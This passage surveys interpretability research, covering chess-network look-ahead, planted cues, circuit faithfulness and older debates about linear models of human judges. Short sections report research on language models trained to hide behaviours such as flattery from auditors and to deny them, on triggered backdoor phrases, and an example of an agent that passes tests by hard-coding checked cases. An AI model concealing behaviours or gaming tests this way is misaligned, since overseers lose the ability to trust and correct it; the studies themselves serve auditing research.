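
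### Evidence that a chess network looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program built around a neural network that receives a position and gives each legal move a probability. In competition, the program also runs a search that tries out many sequences of moves, but researchers have mostly studied the network alone. The network could choose moves by heuristics, such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight", or by look-ahead, which means working out what happens after each move. Heuristics are the simpler explanation, so they are the baseline that an explanation based on look-ahead has to improve on.

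Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, began with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed those that a much smaller chess network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500. The small network serves as a heuristic baseline, since whatever method it uses fails on the remaining puzzles. But Leela's success on them doesn't prove that it looks ahead, because a larger network could have more and better heuristics.

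In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move.

Leela is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can patch the activations of one square at a time. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a copy of the position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output, so that patching would target computations that Leela performs and the small network doesn't.

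They then copied activations from the altered position into the original one. Doing this at layer 10 for the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Even the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves averaged only 0.55.

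They also found an attention head, L12H12, that often moves information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting the connection between these two squares to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections usually had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its destination square. This should stop the network from working out what the piece does after it arrives. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

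A probe identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

The evidence applies to positions that the researchers selected because they seemed to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%. For L12H12 the order reversed, and the single connection mattered less than the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play.

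Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves and to alternative lines. He sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because this affected the results considerably. Patching the fifth move's destination had a strong effect if the opponent had just captured on the square of the third move, but almost none if the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to.

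The evidence is much weaker for the seventh move. Patching its destination had only a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one on a random network. "Seven moves ahead" counts the current move and the opponent's replies, so the player makes four of the moves and the opponent makes three.

To study alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. He patched the third-move square of one line to see how this affected the other. Disrupting either line often made the other more likely, as one would expect if the later moves in each line count in its favour. The groups he plots are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

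Cruz concludes that he can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The head L12H12 seems to do the same job for the third and fifth moves, and to a small extent for the seventh, which suggests a procedure that the network can apply at different depths. But L12H12 also responds much more strongly to some capture patterns than others and to positions that lead to checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when there is no checkmate. These differences could instead reflect pattern matching. Together, the chess studies show that information linked to later moves affects the first move in many difficult positions, but they don't identify the procedure that produces that information.

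### Puzzles that the chess network solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions in which Leela doesn't play the winning moves that look-ahead finds, even though it may be able to look ahead. They used the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. For a chosen layer, they zeroed everything that later layers would add, kept the later rescaling steps, and used the network's usual output stage to turn the result into move probabilities.

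These early outputs are weak but meaningful. Sandmann and colleagues had versions of the network that stopped at different layers play each other, and estimated their Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. The rating was 351 with no layers, 1,082 at layer 10, 1,670 just before the last layer, and 2,268 for the full network.

The full network solved 88.6% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. An earlier layer had solved some of the puzzles it failed, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles. They then searched a larger collection using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficult positions and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves were on the board, so the network missed only the first move of the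 winning line.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the forgotten puzzles. A puzzle could count as forgotten by luck because each of the network's many layers has a chance to favour the right move, just as each of many n-gram rules has a chance to match a prediction. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the top choice after the last attention step, just before the final group of neurons. In those puzzles, the network seems to have switched to a wrong move only at the very end of its computation.

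Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and found the same pattern as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. The square of the third move was unusually important in the middle and later layers. In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing the single L12H12 connection had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

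The most direct test covered puzzles where patching had found look-ahead and the correct move was the top choice just before the last layer. Cutting that one connection displaced the correct move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, so look-ahead was helping to produce it in those cases. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead "operates normally" in forgotten puzzles in general. Their evidence is mostly averages, so it doesn't show that look-ahead found the solution in every forgotten puzzle.

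To explain why the network changed its choice, they examined the moves it played. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and most of the correct first moves were checks or captures. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network instead played a quiet move, one that neither checks nor captures. Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of cases, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

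This pattern suggested a heuristic that favours safe moves. To measure it, Sandmann and colleagues used scores from Stockfish 8, an older chess program with hand-written formulas for properties such as king safety and threats. For a property c, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

preference for c = Σ p(m) · [c(after move m) − c(before)]

Here p(m) is the probability the layer assigns to move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

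They then tested whether this shift affected the network's choices. Using ordinary positions, they calculated which change in the layer 13 activations would make the full network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations in the opposite direction. They chose the strength of the push on half of the puzzles and measured its effect on the other half. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the strength that worked best on all 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. With the same setting, it also solved 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

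These results show that the direction affects the choice between safe and aggressive moves, since random directions helped much less. They are weaker evidence that a safety heuristic had overridden look-ahead. With the push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles for which the logit lens had shown no solution at any layer, and so no earlier solution to restore. Most winning moves in these puzzles are forcing, so a general push towards attack should help whether or not the network has already found the answer. Testing the push on positions where an attacking move is tempting but wrong would help to separate these explanations.

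Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the preference for safety, and that Stockfish's formulas are only a substitute for whatever the network represents. They also didn't measure how well a rule such as "play the safest move" predicts Leela's ordinary choices. The figure of 68.3% quiet moves comes from positions they selected because the network gets them wrong, so it doesn't measure how well the rule fits in general.

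Leela's network is trained to match how often a search tries each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which suggests that the network did not learn the mistake by copying the search. They think the network learned to prefer safety because this works well in most games, and then applied that preference to rare positions where it is wrong. In competition, the program's search can usually correct the mistake, but it takes longer than if it started from the moves favoured just before the last layer.

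The forgotten puzzles show that studying only a network's internals or only its choices can mislead. A researcher who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted that the network would play the winning move. Someone who saw only the final move would probably have concluded that the network never found the winning one.

### Where the outputs and the internals agree

The table compares the two kinds of evidence. The chess puzzles have two rows because the network's final choice matches the result of look-ahead in one group but not in the other.

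| Case | Where the evidence agrees | Where it parts |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | The cheese's position affects the network's choice. | Three distances predict many choices, but the interventions didn't test whether the network uses those distances. |
| Quantities | Numerals and units affect the answer separately. | The outputs fit a rule based mainly on signs, but the interventions would also fit exact addition. |
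| Chess, solved puzzles | The network plays the winning first move, and information linked to later moves helps it do so. | Success could come from look-ahead or from better heuristics, and the interventions don't fully separate look-ahead from pattern matching. |
| Chess, forgotten puzzles | Later layers favour safer moves, and so does the final choice. | The final move is wrong, although earlier layers favoured the right one and look-ahead contributed to it in at least some cases. |

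## Tests on systems whose true rule is known

Nobody knows what procedure the maze, measurement and chess networks follow, so an explanation of them can pass every available test and still be wrong. Researchers can check their methods of inference only on systems whose procedure they already know, either because they wrote the rule or because they trained a network to depend on a particular cue.

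A network may learn a different rule from the one behind its data, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out. In *UNMASK*, the researchers found ten surface cues correlated with the labels in MNLI. They edited each cue out of sentence pairs without changing how their meanings were related, and checked whether the predictions changed. BERT depended on nine of the cues and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. A researcher who plants a cue therefore also has to check that the network uses it.

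### Predicting choices made by a known rule

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, used networks to predict the decisions of a known rule, whereas most of the studies described so far use a simple rule to predict a network's decisions. Xie wanted to test the common inference that if removing an input from a model of someone's choices lowers the model's accuracy, the size of the loss measures how much the person relied on that input.

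The choices come from a restless bandit task, which has four options whose payoffs drift over 200 rounds. A simulated participant keeps an estimate Q of each option's payoff. After choosing an option and receiving a reward r, it updates that option's estimate:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

It then gives each option the score

w × (Q compared with the average) + (1 − w) × (habit)

where habit is +1 or −1 for the option it chose last, depending on the participant, and 0 for the others. It picks the option with the highest score 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. At w = 1, only rewards and chance affect its choices.

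Xie trained two networks from scratch, a transformer and a GRU (which reads a sequence one step at a time), and fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-70B. He also fitted a simple learning model that updates its estimates in the same way as the participants but has only two adjustable parameters, with the same values for every participant. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model assigned to the actual choice. Guessing has a loss of 1.386.

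At w = 1, Llama's loss was 0.392, close to the true rule's 0.356. Llama gave the actual choices a geometric mean probability of 68%, and the true rule gave them 70%. Xie then kept each participant's choices but replaced the rewards with another participant's. Llama's loss rose by only 0.194 and its mean probability fell to 56%, while the true rule's loss rose by 2.067 and its mean probability fell to 9%. Someone who had only the Llama result might wrongly conclude that rewards had little effect on the participants' choices.

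Llama could still predict choices without the right rewards because past choices contain much of the same information. A participant who keeps choosing one option has probably been getting good rewards from it. A separate copy of Llama trained on choices alone had a loss of 0.475.

To compare the responses in more detail, Xie measured how much each model's probabilities changed after the swap:

response error = average of ½ Σ |Δp(a) − Δq(a)|

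Here Δp(a) is the change in the model's probability for option a, Δq(a) is the change in the true rule's probability for the same option, and the sum runs over the options. Suppose the swap moves 0.9 of the true rule's probability from one option to another, but only 0.2 of the model's. The error is ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7.

| Model, at w = 1 | Loss with real rewards | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.392 | 0.539 |
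| GRU | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple learning model | 0.556 | 0.407 |

On the bandit task, the simple model predicted worst but had the most faithful response. In Xie's other task, participants search a 5 × 5 grid on which neighbouring squares have similar payoffs. There Llama beat the simple model on both loss (1.946 against 2.182) and response error (0.368 against 0.487). The simple model's response may have been faithful on the bandit task partly because the model shares the participants' updating rule. Unlike the true rule for the grid, it can't use the reward from one square to estimate the reward from a neighbouring one.

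The size of the effect also depends on how one removes the information. In a further check on the bandit task, setting every reward to 50 raised the true rule's loss about half as much as swapping did. Deleting the rewards from the transformer's input raised its loss by 0.257 even at w = 0, when rewards did not affect the choices. Removing an input from a fitted model can therefore make that input seem either more or less important than it is.

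Llama's results come from a single training run at each value of w, so they are weak evidence about language models in general. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that the inference can fail. Anyone who fitted a surrogate to a network and then removed cues from the surrogate would face the same problem. Freedman and Toni avoided it by deleting attributes from the language model's own input.

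### Planting a cue and looking for it

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to a network's output. Different methods often disagree, and on ordinary inputs there is no way to tell which is right. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created inputs for which they knew which words determined the label. To collections of film reviews and online comments, they added texts containing invented words, such as "#0" and "#1", that set the label regardless of the rest of the text. In some versions one word was enough, while in others the label depended on two words appearing together or on their order.

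They then checked that the networks had learned the rule. On new texts where only the invented words predicted the label, networks trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The invented words should therefore get the highest attribution scores. The table shows what share of the top-scoring words (one or two, depending on the rule) were invented words, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network.

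| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The gradient is a list of numbers that measure how quickly the output changes as a word's embedding changes. The first method uses the gradient's overall magnitude, and the second multiplies the gradient by the embedding. LIME masks random words, records how the network's output changes, and fits a linear surrogate model to the results. LIME was very good at finding one-word rules but less reliable when the rule needed two words.

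No method was best for both networks, and small details affected the scores. For example, averaging the gradient's numbers instead of using their overall size lowered the score for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if no signal did this for more than 10%.

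Attribution maps usually highlighted the tag when an image had one, even for networks that didn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that didn't, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the network used it. All the attribution methods had trouble with the blurred background.

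On images without the tag, most methods produced different maps for the two kinds of network, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a user who has only one network and no reason to suspect a tag has nothing to compare its maps with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network. Participants who hadn't been warned about possible planted signals did not clearly reject the faulty networks, whatever type of explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only users of TCAV clearly rejected them, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept the user specifies, so the user must already suspect that concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may still reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation when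 the cue is unknown.

More recent studies have traced how networks process planted cues. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) added actors' names to film reviews, with one name appearing only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Even when just 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, inserting the name associated with the opposite sentiment lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

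They used activation patching to trace the effect to an early layer of neurons and a few late attention heads. They then gave the network reviews with random names, but patched in the activations this circuit had when the "negative" actor was present. This reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Disabling the heads reduced the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and barely affected reviews with their original names. The circuit is clearly part of the mechanism, but the rest of the effect must come through other parts of the network.

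Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied language models that their developers had trained to switch from English to French or German after a certain three-word phrase. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used F1 to score how well each feature detected the phrase. A feature has an F1 of 1 if it responds to every prompt containing the phrase and to nothing else.

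In one set of runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for each language had the same F1, 0.946, but changing these features had very different effects.

| Best result | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts without the phrase that switched language when a feature was strengthened | 95% | 7% |
| Fall in switching after removing the selected features | 38 points | 2 points |

The German phrase causes the switch, so the 2-point fall doesn't show that the model ignores the phrase. The features detect the phrase but apparently don't mediate its effect.

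Attribution scores for such features have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that scores from different methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other but agreed poorly with the effects of changing the features. Agreement between explanation methods therefore can't replace testing those effects directly. On pairs of texts with a known difference, the methods located added sentiment fairly well (AUC 0.792) but did hardly better than guessing on removed sentiment (0.520).

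### Circuits with a known reference

Researchers often choose between circuits by how faithful each is to the full network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. They used ten small transformers built to contain a specified circuit, and four tasks in pretrained language models where earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. The mechanism is known for certain only in the ten built models.

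The test compared pairs of circuits of equal size. The faithfulness score measured how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. The second measure, taken on 100 other prompts, was mostly how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

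Four automatic search methods found the circuits. The table shows the share of misranked pairs for three ways of replacing the activations outside the circuit.

| Replacement | Pretrained models | Built models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt (resampling) | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

For the pretrained models, the rate with resampling ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the search method. Most of these mistakes were small. The preferred circuit was worse by an average of only one or two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 test prompts.

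The errors with zeros were often much larger. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues altered the reference circuit by swapping some of its parts for others. In one built model, 72% of the altered circuits had a better faithfulness score than the real circuit when zeros replaced the other activations, even though they matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With resampling, only 1% of the comparisons in that model were wrong.

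The comparison between replacements is somewhat unfair because the test of behaviour on new prompts always used resampling, which gives scores based on resampling an advantage. That advantage can't explain why circuits that match the model so badly outscore the real circuit, but it may account for some of the smaller differences in the table.

Geng and colleagues think misranking happens because the parts inside a circuit receive unusual inputs when the rest of the network is altered. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the activations outside the circuit to their normal values, which corrected the ranking in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 sets of restorations for each pair, so it would help to know how often the same search could reverse a correct ranking.

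Matching the network on new prompts doesn't identify the true circuit either. In nine of the ten built models, circuits found by the EAP-IG method matched the full model's answers more often, on average, than the reference circuit did. In one case they matched 99.8% of the answers, compared with 97.3% for the reference.

### From small systems to large ones

The failures in these tests are useful warnings about larger networks, because a method that gives the wrong answer for a simple, known rule needs a special reason to be trusted on a complicated one. The successes are harder to extend to other networks. For example, Bastings and colleagues' results didn't even carry over from BERT to an LSTM trained on the same texts.

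Planted cues also tend to predict the label more reliably than natural ones. When Eshuijs and colleagues put the actors' names in 1% of reviews, and each name always matched its label, the network misclassified every review containing the name that matched the opposite label. When each name appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and matched its label 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points. Word overlap in MNLI is closer to the second case, because it is rare in the training pairs and sometimes points to the wrong label.

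The way researchers train a behaviour into a model can make it unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with up to 32 billion parameters, each trained further on one narrow topic or behaviour. The differences between their activations and the original models' revealed the purpose of the training, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper argues that ordinary training on varied data would leave much weaker traces, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the narrow training data.

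Using a larger model doesn't solve this problem by itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) taught 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, to versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used either documents describing the behaviour or example conversations, then trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator could question each model and make ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write varied text for the tested model to continue.

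With that tool, success reached 87% on one group of models taught from documents. The gains were much smaller for models taught from conversations, and mostly disappeared after stronger training against confessing. Tools that examine the models' activations helped somewhat with the easier document-trained models but little with those taught from conversations. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour, and a behaviour that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find than any of these.

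Geng and colleagues' results are another reason not to rely on artificial systems alone. Misranking was more common in the pretrained models than in the built ones for every type of replacement, although the tasks and circuits also differed.

Xie tried to make his test more realistic by generating the choices with a neural network instead of a simple rule. In one version, the generator was a GRU trained on reward-based choices, with a new random output layer. A newly trained GRU predicted the generator's choices better than the simple learning model did in all 21 conditions, but responded more faithfully to swapped rewards in only 12. This is weaker evidence than the original experiment because the generator hardly responded to rewards. Even in the condition where it used them most, swapping them raised its loss by only 0.043.

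## Arguments over whether a well-fitting rule is an explanation

Psychologists fitted surrogate models to human judgments long before anyone fitted them to neural networks. Clinicians judged patients from their test scores, and researchers looked for a weighted sum of the scores that reproduced those judgments. These sums often fitted very well, but psychologists disagreed about whether a good fit explained how the clinicians reached their judgments.

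### Linear models of human judges

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes two judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. The predictions of a linear regression correlated 0.948 with one judge's ratings and 0.829 with the other's. When the judges rated the same people again several days later, their new ratings correlated 0.876 and 0.836 with their old ones. The regression therefore matched the first judge's original ratings more closely than the judge's own second ratings did.

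Another of Hoffman's examples is a psychologist who rated people's sociability and said that he looked for patterns, such as scores that mattered only in pairs or only when they were extreme. Hoffman built a model with these features, and it correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggests that people may like to think they are more complex than they are, though he warns against generalising from one case.

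Yet Hoffman didn't conclude that the judges added up weighted scores. If a judge's verdicts fit J = X + Y, they fit J = √(X² + 2XY + Y²) equally well as long as X + Y isn't negative, because the two formulas then give the same result. But the formulas describe different steps. Hoffman writes that even perfect prediction would not mean that someone had "discovered" the mental process.

Hoffman called weighted-average models of human judges paramorphic, a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures. The formula is correct for both and predicts much of their behavior, but it leaves out the structure. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) takes "paramorphic" to mean that the judges did not compute a weighted average. Hoffman claimed only that nobody knew how accurately the model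 represented the judges' process. His evidence supports only this weaker claim, because the model would also fit well if a judge really did add up the scores.

### Why weighted sums fit so well

*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) gives three reasons why a linear model can do well even if the true relationship isn't linear.

- In the situations psychologists studied, a higher score on a given cue usually pushed the outcome the same way whatever the other cues were. Weighted sums approximate almost any relationship of this kind.
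- Random error in the outcome shrinks all the weights by about the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative sizes.
- Random error in the cues makes the true relationship look straighter. If the answer is yes only when two scores both pass a cut-off, for example, noisy measurement blurs the corner of that rule into something close to a straight line.

All three can apply to a surrogate model of a neural network. The researcher's cues are usually rough measures of what the network responds to, so a linear surrogate could fit a network that combines its inputs quite differently.

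The weights may not mean much either. Researchers had noticed that a linear model fitted to a judge's predictions often predicted the actual outcome better than the judge did. In 1971 Dawes attributed this to the model capturing the judge's sound principles and leaving out the effects of tiredness and boredom. He then had an assistant build 10,000 models with random weights for each dataset, keeping only the direction of each cue's effect. He and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

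| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

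The random models did about as well as the models of the judges, so the latter's success was no evidence that they had captured anyone's expertise. Dawes wrote of his earlier explanation, "I was wrong." He and Corrigan concluded that the important steps are choosing the right cues and then adding them up.

These correlations are with the outcome, but the reason behind them also affects how well a model fits a judge. Weighted sums of the same cues tend to resemble each other. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of

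(1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²) = 0.80

although one gives Y twice the weight of X and the other does the reverse. If X and Y themselves have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to about 0.93. A researcher who fitted the wrong weights to a judge, or to a language model, could therefore still report a high fit. Freedman and Toni's comparison with equal weights guards against this mistake.

A linear rule can also fit well without being the best-fitting rule. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed a well-known set of clinicians' judgments and found that models including the spread of each patient's scores fitted better than the linear model.

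### Whether prediction is enough

Hoffman accepted the gap between his models and the mental process because he thought that a model that predicts well and leads to testable conclusions offers a kind of explanation that "suffices for scientific purposes". Many researchers still hold a similar view. A good argument for it is that an opaque model that predicts accurately may be more useful than a theory that is easy to understand but often wrong.

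*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* accepts that prediction is valuable but objects to calling it explanation. The paper concerns language models that predict people's choices and give reasons for them. Most of the studies described so far instead try to explain a model's decisions, but the argument applies to them too. A system could predict a choice from one set of cues and then give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. Passing a test is not evidence of explanation if such a system would also pass it.

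The paper sets four conditions for claiming more than a good fit. Researchers should specify what they want to explain, rule out weaker accounts that would predict the same results, choose evidence suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the conditions they tested. For example, researchers might attribute people's choices to a dislike of losses because a model based on that dislike predicts which gambles they accept. To support this claim, the researchers could change what counts as a loss, or use gambles for which a dislike of losses and a general dislike of risk predict different choices.

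The word-overlap rule for BERT meets only some of these conditions. The claim is specific, and BERT's results on HANS are good evidence against the rival view that BERT works out the grammar. But McCoy and colleagues' results don't rule out that some other trait of the sentences caused the yes answers. By this standard, the rule counts as a predictor of BERT's answers on sentences like those in HANS.

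Xie's experiment with simulated participants shows why the disagreement over what counts as an explanation matters in practice. The fine-tuned Llama model predicted the participants' choices better than the simple learning model did, but on the bandit task it was worse at predicting how those choices would change when the rewards were swapped. Llama is therefore the better choice for forecasts under familiar conditions, but anyone who plans to change the conditions needs to know what the choices depend on, which ordinary predictive accuracy doesn't measure. Nguyen's separate complaint about his n-gram rules also concerns what a rule can be used for, since they describe predictions but give no way to tell in advance which rule will apply.

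### Better behavioural tests or a look inside

If ordinary outputs can't separate two explanations, researchers can design better tests of behaviour. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, recommend this for AI agents, systems that take a series of actions to reach a goal. They describe two agents that fix a bug in a program. One finds the underlying fault, while the other adds special answers for the cases the tests check. Both pass the tests, but reading their edits would show the difference.

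They put the general point in terms of identification. Let M be a score, such as whether the program passes its tests, and let φ be the property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. If two agents A and B have

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

then the score doesn't identify the strategy. A good behavioural test is an additional measurement that comes out differently whenever φ does. One example they cite involves simulated walking robots. A very simple controller that repeats a rhythm without using any sensors scored about as well as controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept working.

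Cherep and colleagues say that studies of a network's internals can support strong claims about causes, but that these claims are difficult to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other settings. They don't test whether rules about behaviour carry over better, and the evidence on networks is mixed. Disabling a few attention heads largely removed Qwen's sensitivity to irrelevant details in physics problems but had no reliable effect in Llama, which supports their view. But rules about behaviour can be just as specific to one setting or network. The two-sign rule for comparing quantities failed when questions mixed metric and imperial lengths, and the overlap rule fits some copies of BERT far better than others.

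Like conflict cases, behavioural tests can't distinguish strategies that always lead to the same behaviour. Cherep and colleagues regard behavioural tests and work on a network's internals as complementary, with the first revealing a pattern and the second showing how the network produces it.

Lee and colleagues put more weight on a network's internals. They argue that evaluation alone often can't settle what a model understands, and cite the dispute over whether inference networks ignore the premise. That example supports them less than they suggest, because Srikanth and Rudinger answered much of the question by rewriting premises and recording the network's answers, without examining its activations.

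Their hypothetical example about translation is more convincing. "The doctor" has no gender in English, but its Spanish translation must be masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that researchers find a neuron that makes the network produce the masculine form. They could describe it as a neuron for doctors, which would mean that the network infers gender from profession, or as a neuron for men, which wouldn't. Both descriptions fit every training sentence, but researchers could tell them apart by testing the network on sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs.

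This example also shows that looking inside a network can still leave rival explanations. The neuron has a known effect, but its role is ambiguous until someone tests it on new inputs. Lee and colleagues therefore ask that claims about internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods against these standards, not including activation patching or ablation, and none clearly meets all three. Attention maps, which display how strongly a model connects different tokens, fail all three. Probing does best, rated yes on reproducibility and maybe on the other two.

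### Rules of inference for claims about internals

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, try to spell out the steps between a finding about a network's internals and a claim about its mechanism. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers have had to face the same gaps. Their advice is to ask:

- how much the result depends on the method of measurement;
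- whether neurons, circuits or something else is the right level to study;
- whether the network uses the information that researchers can read from it;
- what a component does, beyond the fact that it matters;
- how the components depend on each other;
- what stays the same in other networks and conditions.

Studies of songbirds show why knowing that a component matters isn't enough. When researchers temporarily silenced a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once, but birds recovered after the region was permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that receive signals from it, so the immediate effect exaggerated the region's own contribution. Ablating part of a neural network can mislead in the opposite direction, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing attention head and make it seem less important than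 it is.

Researchers may have to disturb components in combination to find out how they depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. After researchers briefly silenced the relevant brain area on one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for that movement. After they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't return before the delay ended. The two sides evidently held partly redundant copies of the plan, and either could restore the other, which silencing one side alone would not have established.

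The same distinction applies to Llama's arithmetic. Zeroing the neurons for a heuristic shows that they matter for the prompts it covers. The claim that these neurons form a bag of heuristics needs evidence about how they work together. Nikankin and colleagues provided some by removing neurons from several heuristics at once.

Hu and colleagues' list helps researchers find the weak step in an argument, but it doesn't specify how much evidence each step needs or how to choose when several explanations pass every test, as happened with the many circuits for XOR. Researchers who follow the list could still disagree about which explanation to accept, so it matters which one they start from.

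### Whether the simplest rule should be the default

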